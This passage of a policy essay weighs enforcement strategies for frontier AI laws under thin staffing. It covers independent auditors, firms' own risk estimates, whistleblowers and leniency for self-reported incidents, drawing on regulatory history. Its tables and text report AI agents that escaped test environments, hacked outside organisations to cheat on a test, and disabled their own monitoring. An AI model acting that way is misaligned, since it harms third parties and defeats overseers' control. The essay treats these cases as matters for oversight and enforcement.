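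Outsiders think the office is too small. The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday* (2026) quotes a letter in which five members of the European Parliament told the Commission in May that the office's resources did not match "the scale and complexity of its foreseen tasks." The think tank Pour Demain recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030, according to Christoph. To grow from 36 people to 160, the office would have to add about 31 a year, in addition to replacing everyone who left.

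The office also enforces the AI Act's rules on chatbots, deepfakes and banned practices when a company builds a product on its own general-purpose model, or when the product is part of a very large online platform. Checking whether a chatbot identifies itself as a machine takes staff time that could go to checking how a developer tests for biological risks.

Two sources of scientific help partly make up for the shortage. The European Commission has appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, as the office's lead scientific adviser to support model testing and evaluation, among other things. The office can also call on the 60 independent experts of the Scientific Panel. An outside expert can suggest a good question for an information request in an afternoon, but staff still have to spend weeks comparing the answer with the developer's records.

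Experts also need access to the models and information about incidents. According to The Next Web, the AI Office and its outside evaluators struggled in the months before August to get access to some frontier models, including Anthropic's Mythos. Brando Benifei, the European Parliament's lead on AI, said that when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, "we learned of it from a corporate blog."

### California's ten posts

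California planned to enforce SB 53 with even fewer people. The governor's 2026–27 budget proposed eight posts and $2.2 million for the attorney general's department, and two posts and $618,000 for the Office of Emergency Services, according to the California Senate Budget and Fiscal Review Committee's *Subcommittee No. 5 Agenda* (2026). OpenAI earns the combined $2.8 million in about half an hour. The legislature's analysts never worked out what the Office of Emergency Services' role would require, because late amendments added that role after they had estimated the bill's costs.

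The California Legislature's *Senate Third Reading SB 53* (2025) describes the attorney general's eight posts as attorneys, analysts, IT specialists and legal secretaries in the Consumer Protection Section, with money for outside consultants. This is a sensible team for proving that a company lied, but it would have to hire an expert to find out whether a test for dangerous capabilities was any good. The two posts at the Office of Emergency Services are for setting up the channels that developers and the public use to send in reports.

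In the same budget document, the attorney general's department asked for two lawyers and a secretary to pursue illegal online gambling and expected them to handle one or two cases at a time, each lasting around three years. A frontier AI case would be at least as technical, so the SB 53 team could probably manage only a few.

SB 53 was meant to work without a large inspectorate. It follows the principle of "trust but verify" from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Fei-Fei Li, Jennifer Tour Chayes and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar led for Governor Newsom. In *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, Singer, Bateman and colleagues explain that developers hold much of the expertise, so the law relies on them to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence, while government bodies verify what they say.

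SB 53 relies much more on trust than on verification. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the law provides "no systematic way to verify compliance" and leaves enforcement to press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The lawsuit against OpenAI fits that description, since it followed an incident that OpenAI had itself disclosed. Singer and colleagues also say that California needs to strengthen its capacity for evaluating models.

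A regulator will be slow to hire experts. Of the people who wrote or advised on the Carnegie report, one has since joined the Office of Emergency Services, one Anthropic and another OpenAI. Until it has enough experts, a regulator can rely on auditors, the firm's own risk estimates and plans, and people who saw what happened.

### Auditors whom the firm does not choose

Gujarat, where extra inspections did little to reduce pollution, also required many factories to hire a private auditor to measure their emissions. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor, so an auditor who reported a violation risked losing a customer.

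*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year test of a different arrangement. The researchers chose about half of 473 plants by lottery. At those plants, they assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. They also sent engineers to repeat some of the measurements, and in the second year they paid auditors more for accurate readings.

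Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, the fine dust in smoke. Repeat measurements put the true share at 59%. Many of the false readings fell just below the legal limit, which is consistent with auditors choosing numbers that let plants pass. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to pass a reading that was really over the limit. The plants then cut their emissions by about a fifth of a standard deviation on average, with most of the reduction coming from the dirtiest plants.

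Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time. They already knew how to measure smoke, but they reported more honestly only where the new terms applied. Because the researchers changed several terms together, we can't tell exactly how much each one contributed, but an enforcer could copy all of them.

The first AI audit laws have copied little of it. In Illinois, an auditor and a developer may not have a financial interest in each other, but from 2028 the developer will still choose and pay its auditor. *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) summarises two new California laws. SB 813 creates state-approved "independent verification organizations", and AB 1405 requires AI auditors to register and meet independence standards from 2029. Neither law requires developers to be audited.

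SB 813 could reproduce the old problem in Gujarat. If someone sues a developer over harm from its AI, an audit under the law counts as relevant but not conclusive evidence. A developer that expects to be sued therefore has a reason to buy an audit from whichever auditor is most likely to approve its AI. The journalist Khari Johnson (2026) reports in *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* that lawmakers are still learning about such conflicts of interest, and that more than 200 AI researchers and evaluators signed a letter in September calling for standards for independent evaluators.

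The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) told officials to consider placing verification organisations inside large developers' offices to check safety frameworks and risk assessments. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announced the resulting recommendations on 18 November. They call for mandatory independent testing during training, development and deployment, but are not yet law. If the legislature adopts them, the state should assign the auditors, developers should pay into a common fund, and a second team should repeat a sample of the tests, because these details mattered in Gujarat and will matter in California too.

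The comparison with Gujarat is also weaker when it comes to repeating the tests. An engineer with a probe can measure how much dust is in a chimney. A second AI auditor can check whether the first reported a test honestly, but both may be using a test that misses what the model can do. Better incentives make auditors honest, but they don't help if nobody has invented an adequate test.

There are also few people to assign. Christoph describes the pool of independent evaluators qualified to assess frontier models as even thinner than the AI Office's staff. A lottery is easy with hundreds of smoke auditors, but a regulator that needs someone who understands both virology and language models may have a handful of candidates, several of whom have recently worked for a developer. The regulator could still choose among them itself instead of letting the company choose.

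### The firm's own estimate of its risk

Bank regulators have gone further and let banks calculate the risks that determine their own obligations. A bank has to fund part of its lending with shareholders' money, or capital, so that shareholders absorb the first losses. Under older rules, the amount depended on broad categories of loan. Basel II, an international agreement that took effect in Germany in 2007, let banks with approved models use their own estimates of how likely each borrower was to default. This looked like a way to use the banks' knowledge of their borrowers, which supervisors lacked.

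It also rewarded banks for rating their loans optimistically. A bank that rated a €100 million group of loans as safe might need €4 million of capital instead of €8 million, and could use the difference to lend more.

In *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (2022), Markus Behn, Rainer Haselmann and Vikrant Vig examined what German banks did. Banks moved their loans to the new system in stages, so the researchers could compare loans under both systems at the same time, even loans to the same company. Banks that used their own models systematically understated the risk, and did so more when they had more to gain. In an earlier version of the paper, the actual default rate exceeded the estimates by 0.5 to 1 percentage points.

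Banks charged higher interest on the loans they had reported as safer. This suggests that their lending staff knew these loans were riskier than reported, and that the models' failure to predict the financial crisis does not fully explain the low risk estimates. Large banks gained most, because smaller ones could not afford to build the models.

AI developers face a similar temptation. A company's own framework may require expensive safeguards or a delay if the company concludes that its new model could substantially help someone make a biological weapon. The company can release the model on time if it decides that the model falls just short of that threshold. The people who make this judgement may be sincere and still resolve every doubt in the company's favour.

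The German researchers could at least compare predictions with outcomes. If a bank predicts that 1% of 10,000 borrowers will default and 2% do, it sees 200 defaults instead of 100, too many to blame on bad luck. But if a developer puts the annual chance of a catastrophe at 1 in 1,000 when it is really 1 in 100, there is still a 90% chance that ten years will pass without one.

A regulator can avoid part of this problem by asking developers to predict events that happen often. A developer could forecast how many times its agents will breach containment in the next quarter, what share of outside attempts to defeat a safeguard will succeed, or how many hours staff will take to notice an incident. Officials without special training could then compare the forecasts with the results. If a company's forecasts about small failures are regularly too optimistic, the regulator has reason to put less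 trust in what it says about large ones.

The interest rates in the German study suggest that a regulator could also compare what a company tells it with what the company tells people who have money at stake. Uuk reports that Anthropic and OpenAI are preparing to list their shares. A company that sells shares to the public has to describe its main risks to investors. If a developer calls a danger remote in its safety report and serious in its prospectus, officials have good reason to ask why the two accounts differ.

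#### British supervision before 2008

Supervisors had to approve the German banks' models, yet they missed the understatement. British supervisors deferred to banks on much more than their models. *The Turner Review* (2009), by Adair Turner, then chairman of the Financial Services Authority (FSA), described the beliefs behind the agency's supervision before the crisis. One was that senior managers and boards were better placed than regulators to judge the risks of their business and could be relied on to strike the right balance. Supervisors therefore focused more on whether a bank had proper systems and processes than on whether its strategy was safe.

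This style of supervision failed at Northern Rock, a mortgage bank. In June 2007 the FSA approved the bank's use of its own risk models, which lowered its capital requirement, and the next month the bank announced a 30% dividend increase. In September it needed emergency support from the Bank of England, and customers queued to withdraw their savings. The bank collapsed because it depended on short-term borrowing, not because of a wave of bad mortgages, so a perfect credit model would not have saved it. An official who asked how the bank would pay its debts if lenders stopped lending might have noticed the danger. Turner recommended a more intrusive style, with more supervisors, better technical skills and a willingness to challenge a bank's strategy.

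"Trust but verify" starts, as the FSA did, from the observation that the firm knows more than the regulator, which is correct in both cases. But a firm that knows the risk may not want to reduce it, and its superior knowledge also makes it easier to explain away a problem. An AI regulator with ten posts cannot judge the result of a developer's risk process, so it could easily slip into checking only that the process exists.

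### Rules that hold a firm to its own plan

A regulator can also require each firm to study its own risks, write a plan and carry it out. *Management-Based Regulation* (Cary Coglianese and David Lazer, 2003) contrasts this approach with rules that prescribe a technology, such as a particular filter, and rules that prescribe a result, such as a maximum level of pollution.

Food safety is one example. A meat processor has to work out where bacteria could enter or survive, set a limit at each of those points, such as a minimum cooking temperature, and keep records to prove that it stayed within the limit. An inspector can read the temperature log, and can question a plan that has no cooking limit, without knowing the best way to run that factory.

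Coglianese and Lazer argued that each type of rule suits different conditions. If the regulator can measure the result, it should prescribe the result and leave the method to the firm. If firms are similar and the regulator knows what works, it can prescribe the technology. Planning rules make sense when results are hard to measure and no single method suits every firm.

Frontier AI meets the first of these conditions, but the second applies less well. Frontier developers resemble one another far more than a cannery resembles a slaughterhouse. Regulators instead struggle to prescribe a method because the best one is unknown and may change within months. That is a reason to prefer plans for now, but it becomes weaker as developers settle on common practices, such as isolating tests of dangerous agents from the internet.

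#### Evidence from toxic chemicals

In *Are Management-Based Regulations Effective?* (2007), Lori Bennear tested whether planning rules change anything. Fourteen American states required factories that used toxic chemicals to review their production and plan how to use or release less of them. Most of these states did not require factories to carry out the plan. Bennear used data on about 31,000 factories to compare those in the fourteen states with those elsewhere.

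Plants with a planning duty cut their releases of toxic chemicals by more than plants without one, and were more likely to change their production to create less waste. The difference in releases was close to 30%, even though in many places the law required only a document. This gap faded about six years after a state adopted its law, probably because plants found the cheap improvements in their first review and had fewer left to find in later ones.

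These factories had two advantages that AI developers lack. They had paid for the chemicals that escaped, so planning could save them money, and their managers could check whether a plan had worked by measuring the chemicals in kilograms. However, the factories reported their own releases, so some of the reported improvement may not have been real.

#### Promising little under SB 53

SB 53 goes further than most of those state laws because it requires a large developer to both write and carry out a frontier AI framework. This gives the developer an incentive to write vaguely, and a simple example shows how strong that incentive can be.

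If a developer releases five models a year, promises ten specific tests for each, and its staff have a 4% chance of missing any given test, it can expect to break its framework twice a year and face up to $2 million in penalties. A rival that promises only "appropriate testing" could run half as many tests without committing a violation that an official could easily prove. The penalties would be trivial to either company, but the more careful developer would risk two public lawsuits a year because its promises were precise.

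A developer can also weaken its promises later by amending its framework. A company that realizes it will miss a promised test could drop the promise shortly before the release. It would have to explain the change publicly, which has some value, but the leading developers have already weakened earlier promises to pause without losing many customers.

Singer and colleagues list how detailed a framework should be among the choices that will shape the law's effect for years. The attorney general cannot set the level of detail by rule, but can reward precision in other ways. The attorney general could publish a comparison of the frameworks, listing which companies name their tests, set deadlines and say who can stop a release. This would require only careful reading. The attorney general could also use the state's general powers of investigation to ask a developer what "appropriate" meant in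 practice for its last three releases. If the developer describes three very different levels of testing, the state has grounds to ask whether the published description was misleading. Finally, the attorney general could say in advance that developers will not be sued if they make an honest mistake in following an ambitious framework and promptly correct it.

Newsom's November recommendations would limit the problem by having the state set baseline standards that every developer must meet. An enforcer could then penalise a developer for having a weak framework as well as for breaking it. The state has few people who could write these standards, but it could start from the existing frameworks. Stelling and colleagues found that a company copying the best current practice on every criterion would score three times the median, so the state could raise most companies' standards considerably without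 inventing new practices. It would need to revise the standards every year or so to avoid ending up like OSHA, which enforces exposure limits from half a century ago.

### Employees, customers and rivals

An employee who witnessed a decision can save an investigator months of technical work. Suppose officials suspect that a developer's tests were inadequate. On their own, they would have to find experts, obtain the model and design better tests. But if an employee tells them that executives cancelled the last week of testing on 3 March over the safety team's written objection, they need only a few emails to confirm it.

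Insiders have exposed a good deal of financial fraud. Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied 216 cases of alleged fraud at large American companies in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010). Employees brought 17% of the cases to light, compared with 10% for auditors and 7% for the SEC. In health care, where employees who report fraud against the government can receive a share of the money it recovers, they brought 41% of cases to light, compared with 14% in other industries.

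The AI Office has opened three channels for reporting problems. Any person or organisation can complain about AI systems that the office supervises. Companies that build products on someone else's model can report the provider for failings in areas such as documentation, copyright or cybersecurity. People who work with a provider can use a confidential whistleblower tool. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (Gao, 2026) explains the legal basis of these channels for Chinese readers.

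Each group knows different things. A downstream company may notice that a model doesn't behave as documented, because its own product stops working. It won't know what happened during training, and may hesitate to report a supplier it depends on. Rivals have the expertise to recognise a weak safeguard, but they also have a motive to exaggerate. Only employees are likely to know that a test was cancelled or a log deleted.

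Most of those employees work outside the EU. European law protects whistleblowers against retaliation, but it would probably not help an engineer dismissed in San Francisco, so Californian protection matters for European enforcement too. SB 53 forbids retaliation, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes that employers must tell staff about their rights and maintain anonymous reporting channels.

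SB 53's own whistleblower protections cover only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments limited who qualifies. A safety tester qualifies, but an engineer on another team who sees agents attacking an outside company may not. California's general whistleblower law would still protect that engineer for reporting a suspected violation of law, but that helps less when the dangerous conduct doesn't clearly break a law.

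The risk of losing money may deter more people from speaking up than the fear of dismissal. Many employees own shares worth more than several years of salary, and a scandal could make those shares less valuable. Until 2024, OpenAI used exit agreements that threatened departing staff with the loss of their shares if they criticised the company. OpenAI said it had never taken anyone's shares, and it dropped the terms after a public outcry. Neither SB 53 nor the AI Act pays whistleblowers, so people who speak up risk a large loss for no financial reward.

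Tips are also limited to what people at the company know, even if whistleblowers are better protected. An employee can reveal what the company knew and ignored, but can't report that a test is missing something if nobody there realises it.

### When a region lost its bank examiners

All of these substitutes still need someone at the agency who can tell a serious warning from a trivial one. An accident of American banking history gives a measure of how much such people matter.

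In 1983 the agency that supervised savings and loan associations, which took deposits and mainly financed homes, moved a regional office covering five southern states from Little Rock, Arkansas, to Dallas. Most of the office's experienced supervisory staff chose not to move, and for a time the region had far fewer examinations. *The Effect of Bank Supervision and Examination on Risk Taking* (John Kandrac and Bernd Schlusche, 2021) used the move as a natural experiment, comparing the region's lenders with others that had kept their examiners.

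The lenders that lost their examiners grew faster and put more money into risky property loans, and their later failures cost more. The same federal rules applied in the rest of the country, so the difference came from having fewer examiners to apply them. Texas suffered a severe oil and property slump later in the decade, which makes the failures hard to interpret. The risky lending is better evidence because it increased before the slump.

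Those lenders presumably noticed that no examiners were coming. AI developers have always worked without examiners, so the risks they take now may already reflect that. If so, the same finding gives some reason to hope that the first competent examiners will reduce those risks even before anyone pays a fine.

If developers hired away ten of the AI Office's 36 evaluators, the office would lose more than a quarter of the unit and what those people had learned about particular companies. Higher salaries would help reduce turnover, and the industry could pay for them, since many bank supervisors already charge the banks they oversee. If ten large developers each paid $5 million a year, which OpenAI earns in less than an hour, the fees would cover 160 specialists at about $300,000 each.

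### What an enforcer can prove now

The violations in the table run from the easiest to prove to the hardest.

| Violation | What the enforcer has to show | Expertise needed | Strategy that can reach it |
|---|---|---|---|
| No published framework or training summary | The document is missing | None beyond reading the law | Sweep, with a standard penalty for those that still do not publish |
| No answer to an information request, or access refused | The request, the deadline and the company's response | Ordinary legal skills | Sweep, then a quick fine |
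| A false statement about safety testing | Internal records contradict what the company said | Investigators with power to demand documents, ideally helped by a whistleblower | Exemplary prosecution |
| A promised test or safeguard left out | The framework contains a specific promise and the records show no such step | An analyst who can read test records | Sweep that samples records, or exemplary prosecution |
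| Poor isolation or monitoring of dangerous agents | The company fell well below common practice | Security engineers, plus knowledge of what other developers do | Sweep to establish common practice, then cooperative escalation; prosecution in flagrant cases |
| Tests too weak to reveal what a model can do | Better tests find dangerous abilities that the company's tests missed | Specialist evaluators with access to the model | Cooperative escalation, with an outside evaluation |
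| An inadequate assessment of catastrophic risk | The company's reasoning was unsound or the remaining risk was too high | The best experts, who may disagree | Cooperative escalation, mostly dialogue and guidance |

California's lawyers and analysts can handle the first four rows with modest outside help. The AI Office can probably get as far as the sixth row for one or two models at a time. No enforcer can yet win reliably on the last row, because the company will find respected experts to defend its assessment. If an enforcer prosecuted such a case and lost, the defeat would protect every other developer as well.

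Proving what happened doesn't help a regulator if the law doesn't cover it. The main facts of OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face were public within days, but SB 53 didn't cover the attack, according to Pho (2026) in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*.

A binding commitment can turn a hard case into an easier one before anything goes wrong. "Adequate isolation" belongs in the fifth row because engineers will disagree about what counts as adequate. But if a provider has promised the AI Office that agents with hacking skills will have no internet access during tests, a later failure belongs in the fourth row.

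If an enforcer stays near the top of the table, developers will notice which violations lead to penalties and may keep excellent records of weak tests, much as the FSA's banks had proper processes but unsafe strategies. An enforcer therefore needs to put some of its scarce experts on the lower rows from the start, even if this work seldom produces a case. The AI Office has begun to do this. Mätzler reports that its first requests included additional questions about systemic-risk duties for the most advanced models.

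Judging those answers will eventually require testing the models, and since August the office has had the power to insist on it.

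## Should a developer that reports its own incident be punished?

Until enforcers can test models themselves, they will learn about most dangerous incidents from the developers. OpenAI announced in July 2026 that its agents had hacked Hugging Face, and California sued the company less than four months later. Another developer that finds a similar incident in its logs that no outsider has noticed now has to consider that reporting it might lead to a lawsuit. If developers keep quiet, enforcers with few experts of their own will lose their best source of information. But if reporting an incident always let a developer escape punishment, developers would have less reason to prevent the next one.

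### A smaller fine for firms that come forward

A firm self-reports when it tells the regulator about its own violation or incident. *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) added self-reporting to Becker's model of deterrence and showed that a regulator can reward it without encouraging violations.

Suppose a firm that breaks a rule has a 10% chance of paying a $100 million fine, so its expected fine is $10 million. If the regulator charges $9.9 million to firms that report themselves, a violator does slightly better by reporting. A firm still deciding whether to break the rule faces almost the same expected fine as before, so the rule deters it almost as well. A firm that dislikes risk would pay somewhat more than $10 million to avoid the gamble.

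The regulator gains much more than the firm does. Suppose 40 of 100 firms have broken the rule and the regulator can investigate one firm in ten. Without self-reporting, it investigates ten firms and catches four violators on average. With self-reporting, all 40 violators come forward, and the regulator investigates six of the other 60 firms to keep up the threat. It collects $396 million in fines instead of $400 million, but it carries out four fewer investigations and learns about 40 violations instead of four. For a regulator that is still finding out what goes wrong inside AI developers, learning about those 36 additional violations could be worth more than the fines.

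The discount for reporting an incident should be smaller when the regulator is more likely to find out anyway. Suppose the fine for an unreported incident is $100 million. If the chance of discovery is 1%, the fine for a reported incident has to be below $1 million for the firm to be better off reporting. If a victim has already traced an attack to the firm and the chance is 90%, that fine can be almost $90 million. Kaplow and Shavell similarly argue that a suspect who confesses should get a larger reduction when the police have less evidence.

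A discount calculated this way keeps deterrence at its existing level, which may be low. A developer that can easily hide an incident has little to fear from the law. Leniency would give the regulator information about that developer, but only a higher chance of detection or a heavier penalty for failing to report would make it more careful.

Some firms will stay silent even under a well-designed scheme. They may underestimate the risk of being caught, know that their violation is unusually hard to find, or not realise they have broken a rule. The last possibility is serious in AI, because a developer that never searches its agents' logs has nothing to report. Punishing developers for what they find could therefore lead them to search their logs less.

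AI developers also answer to several enforcers. California's attorney general could promise a small fine to a developer that reports its own incident, but the report might still lead to a federal subpoena, a European penalty and a private lawsuit. The developer will weigh all of these against the risk of staying silent, so leniency from one enforcer may not be enough to persuade it to report.

### American factories that reported themselves

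Since 1995, the US Environmental Protection Agency has offered reduced penalties to plants that report their own violations under its Audit Policy. According to *Coming Clean...and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2007), a plant had to look for violations systematically, disclose them promptly, correct them and take steps to prevent more. In return, the agency reduced or waived the penalty and gave a loose assurance that it would not refer the case for criminal prosecution. It gave no relief for repeated violations, for those that caused serious harm, or for those that might have put the public in imminent and substantial danger.

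Nearly 3,500 facilities reported their own violations between 1997 and 2003. Many had failed to file a form or label a hazardous material, but some had shipped waste illegally or failed to install pollution controls. Toffel and Short cite earlier research that found plants were more likely to report after an inspection or a prosecution, or when the agency had singled them out for closer scrutiny. That research suggests plants came forward because they feared being caught, though other research does not entirely support its findings.

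Toffel and Short (2011), in *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, found that plants that reported violations and committed to policing themselves improved both their compliance and their environmental performance. Regulators shifted their attention to other plants, and the improvement suggests they were right to do so. The environmental result is more convincing than the compliance result, because a plant that is inspected less can look more compliant simply because inspectors have fewer chances to find violations.

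A working-paper version, Toffel and Short (2008), divided the plants by their past records. After committing to self-policing, plants with clean records had fewer abnormal events that released toxic pollution, but there was no such evidence for plants with worse records. The result suggests that a regulator should treat a careful firm's report as a sign that its internal checks work, but be slower to trust a firm that has often broken the rules.

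Short and Toffel (2010) also found, in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, that plants that promised to police themselves were more likely to follow through when regulators watched them and their competitors closely, and when they had made the promise without an explicit threat of penalties. Plants with poor records were significantly less likely to follow through. Regulators therefore have to keep inspecting firms that promise to police themselves, and may get less from promises they extract with threats.

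Like the paper mills, these plants mostly had problems with known remedies. A developer may report that an agent disabled its monitoring but not know how to prevent it from happening again. The regulator would learn from the report but shouldn't expect the same improvement afterwards.

### An amnesty in the municipal-bond market

In 2014 the SEC combined self-reporting with a sweep. American towns, school districts and hospitals borrow money by selling bonds, usually through financial firms called underwriters. These borrowers, called issuers, promise to give investors regular financial information. When they sell new bonds, the offering document must disclose any significant failure to keep earlier promises, and many of these documents were wrong.

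In March 2014, the SEC announced standard terms for underwriters and issuers that reported such misstatements. Underwriters would pay at most $500,000 each (24/7 Wall St., *SEC Concludes Charges Against 14 Municipal Underwriters*, 2016), and issuers would pay no civil penalty (Bracewell, *SEC Announces 71 Issuer MCDC Settlements*). Issuers also had to adopt procedures and training, catch up on late filings, tell future investors about the settlement and cooperate with any later investigation (SEC, 2016).

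The penalties were low, but the first 36 underwriters still paid $9.29 million in total, an average of about $258,000 each. *Surge of Settlements Under the SEC’s MCDC Initiative Casts Doubt*, by the lawyer Addleman (2015), questions whether they received lenient treatment. If firms doubt they will get the promised discount, fewer will come forward next time.

The SEC settled with 72 underwriters, which it said had 96% of the market, but with only 71 issuers in the main group. *Regulatory Amnesty*, an academic study of the initiative, found that 16% of the underwriters that had worked with non-compliant issuers took part, and that these handled 65% of municipal debt. Only 2% of the non-compliant issuers took part, although anyone could see their violations in public records.

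The likely explanation is that underwriters had more to fear. The SEC regulates them directly, and they sell bonds frequently. It has much less power over towns, and a small town that rarely borrows had little reason to expect SEC scrutiny. Underwriters could also report their clients. According to the law firm Chapman and Cutler, the SEC contacted issuers whose underwriters had reported them, even if the issuers had not reported themselves.

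*The Impact of Regulatory Leniency on Compliance* (Maffett, Samuels and Zhou, 2025) found that offering documents contained fewer false claims about past compliance after the initiative, particularly where the underwriter had taken part. But issuers' compliance with their promise to keep publishing information fell by 9% compared with a group that published voluntarily. Maffett and colleagues suggest that the initiative may have made matters worse by exposing how weak the rules were.

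Reporting can become more truthful while behaviour gets worse. A municipal-bond issuer could tell investors honestly that it had filed late and then file late again. AI developers might likewise report every escape from a test environment without preventing the next one. An amnesty for those who report themselves also needs a threat against those who don't. In December 2016, more than two years after announcing its amnesty terms, the SEC's municipal-bond unit said it would focus on issuers and underwriters that had not reported themselves, according to Chapman and Cutler.

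### What AI developers disclosed in 2026

Developers disclosed some of the 2026 incidents themselves, while others came out through outsiders or a state investigation.

| Date | Incident | How it became public |
|---|---|---|
| 21 July | OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face | OpenAI announced it |
| 31 July | Anthropic's models hacked three organisations during tests | Anthropic announced it |
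| 11 September | OpenAI's agents had targeted RubyGems in May | Independent researchers revealed it |
| September | A Gemini model accessed three companies' systems during a test | Google said so in a statement |
| Early October | OpenAI's internal agents could suppress alerts and disable monitoring | OpenAI reported it |
| 16 November | OpenAI had lost control of agents more than 80 times in testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27 cases | California's lawsuit cited what OpenAI had told investigators |

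In a fairly detailed July announcement, OpenAI said its models had found an unknown software flaw, used stolen credentials, and attacked Hugging Face to cheat on a test, as Boone and The Next Web report. By about the end of July, OpenAI and Anthropic had also informed EU officials of their incidents, according to JURIST's *European Commission tightens oversight on AI companies to combat deepfakes*.

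Politicians and enforcers responded quickly. The Next Web reports that within days two members of Congress introduced a bill that would require developers of expensive models to be able to slow them down or shut them off. California investigated and then sued OpenAI, and the European Commission and the Federal Trade Commission sent formal demands to both OpenAI and Anthropic.

OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed serious incidents, but California has sued only OpenAI. OpenAI had many more known incidents, had not made most of them public, and allegedly obstructed the investigation. Other developers could therefore read the lawsuit as a warning against partial disclosure, rather than as a sign that honesty attracts investigators, if they believe investigators would eventually find what they left out.

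OpenAI may also have had little choice about disclosing the July attack, because Hugging Face had allegedly alerted it and Hugging Face's co-founder already suspected a leading AI lab. Since the victim might have traced the attack to OpenAI anyway, Kaplow and Shavell's argument supports only a small reduction in the penalty. The case for leniency is much stronger for OpenAI's October report, because outsiders would have struggled to discover that agents inside the company could switch off their own monitoring.

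### Mandatory reports and voluntary disclosure

The law already requires some of these reports. The AI Act requires providers to tell the AI Office about serious incidents, so they have no claim to a reward for reporting them. California's SB 53 mostly covers incidents that cause death or injury, so OpenAI was free to tell the state little about the Hugging Face attack. Much of what the public knows about near misses comes from voluntary disclosure, which developers can stop without breaking a reporting rule.

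A legal duty to report doesn't remove the incentive to hide an incident. Suppose a developer believes that a report would bring an 80% chance of a case costing $50 million. Reporting then costs it $40 million on average. If it stays silent, there is a 5% chance that someone will expose the incident and it will have to pay the $50 million plus a penalty for failing to report. With SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million, silence costs $2.55 million on average. The penalty would have to exceed $750 million for reporting to be cheaper.

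The EU's maximum fine for OpenAI, about $1.5 billion, is high enough to deter it from hiding an incident if the Commission is willing to impose it. California's maximum fines are far smaller, so the state has to rely on whistleblowers and subpoenas to expose more hidden incidents, or on leniency for developers that report their own. SB 53 exempts incident reports from public-records requests, which helps a little, but it doesn't guarantee developers a lower penalty for filing them.

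### Leniency for the report, responsibility for the harm

The case for leniency is strongest when a developer reports a near miss that nobody else would have found. Other developers can learn from the report before the same failure hurts someone, and the owner of a hacked system can fix the vulnerability. Boone reports that OpenAI has created a framework for identifying agents that act against the company's instructions or goals. If every case identified with such a framework becomes another count in a lawsuit, competitors will have less reason to build one.

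Enforcers need to be particularly careful with published safety research. California's complaint cites OpenAI's study of how hard it is to supervise capable models. Such studies are useful to every developer and regulator, but a company that fears its research will be cited against it can choose not to publish the next study. An enforcer could say in advance that it will not treat published safety research as proof of a violation, while still using internal records to show what executives did about the problem.

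One argument for punishment is that disclosure should not excuse a danger that a company knew about and ignored. California calls the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). The California Attorney General's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) says the public should not have to pay to protect itself from OpenAI's unsafe experiments. If a company could run a reckless test, publish an account of the damage and owe nothing, it would keep the commercial benefit while its victims would pay for the damage.

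Full immunity would also make reports less informative. Toffel and Short argue that a voluntary report is a credible sign of good intentions partly because reporting has a downside for the firm. If reporting has no downside and earns lighter scrutiny, careless firms have as much reason to report as careful ones, and the regulator can no longer tell them apart.

Enforcers can set a penalty between immunity and full punishment. A developer that reports promptly, preserves its records and fixes the fault could pay a much smaller penalty for the incident, though the discount would shrink if a victim or journalist already knew about it. The developer would still have to compensate anyone it harmed. It would get no discount for ignoring its own staff's warnings, hiding other incidents or repeating a failure it had promised to fix. The Environmental Protection Agency's exclusions for serious harm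 and repeated violations follow similar reasoning.

American aviation goes further for minor mistakes. Pilots can report unsafe events to NASA, which removes identifying details before sharing the lessons. If a pilot reports an inadvertent violation within ten days, the aviation regulator generally imposes no penalty, though this protection doesn't cover accidents or crimes. AI developers could use a similar channel for near misses. But there are so few developers that removing a company's name may not hide its identity, so the written promise of leniency would matter more than anonymity.

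A penalty discount that the attorney general announces after a case has begun may be fair to the defendant, but it cannot have influenced the defendant's decision to report. California and the AI Office would get more from publishing their terms before the next serious incident, preferably together, so that a developer that reports to one is also protected if the other uses the report as evidence.

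### How to detect a chilling effect

Nobody yet knows whether California's lawsuit will make developers more secretive, because the suit was only three weeks old in early December 2026. The investigation alone did not stop OpenAI from publishing its October report on disabled monitoring, which came out after the company received a subpoena. But developers learned only in November that California would quote such reports in court.

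Counting disclosures will not settle the question. Fewer disclosures could mean that developers are hiding incidents or having fewer of them, and a rise could come from better monitoring. The numbers are also small. If developers usually disclose ten incidents a quarter, chance alone could easily produce a quarter with seven.

Incidents that outsiders discover independently offer a better test. Suppose researchers, victims and whistleblowers uncover ten incidents in the year before the lawsuit, six of which developers had already reported to a regulator. If outsiders uncover ten more the next year and developers had reported only three of them, that would suggest developers had become more secretive, even if total reports had risen. The evidence would be stronger if outsiders had looked equally hard in both years.

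If fear of punishment discourages reporting, voluntary accounts of near misses should fall more than mandatory reports, and the drop should be larger at companies that California can easily sue than at developers elsewhere. Reports might also arrive later or leave out causes and internal warnings. If public posts become vague while confidential reports to the AI Office stay detailed, only outsiders will have lost information.

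The most worrying evidence would be changes inside the companies, such as deleting agents' logs sooner, putting investigations under lawyers' control to keep the findings confidential, or no longer funding searches for old incidents. Regulators can ask about each of these in an information request, and should record the answers now, while they can still find out what developers did before the lawsuit.

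## How do the strategies compare for a handful of AI developers?

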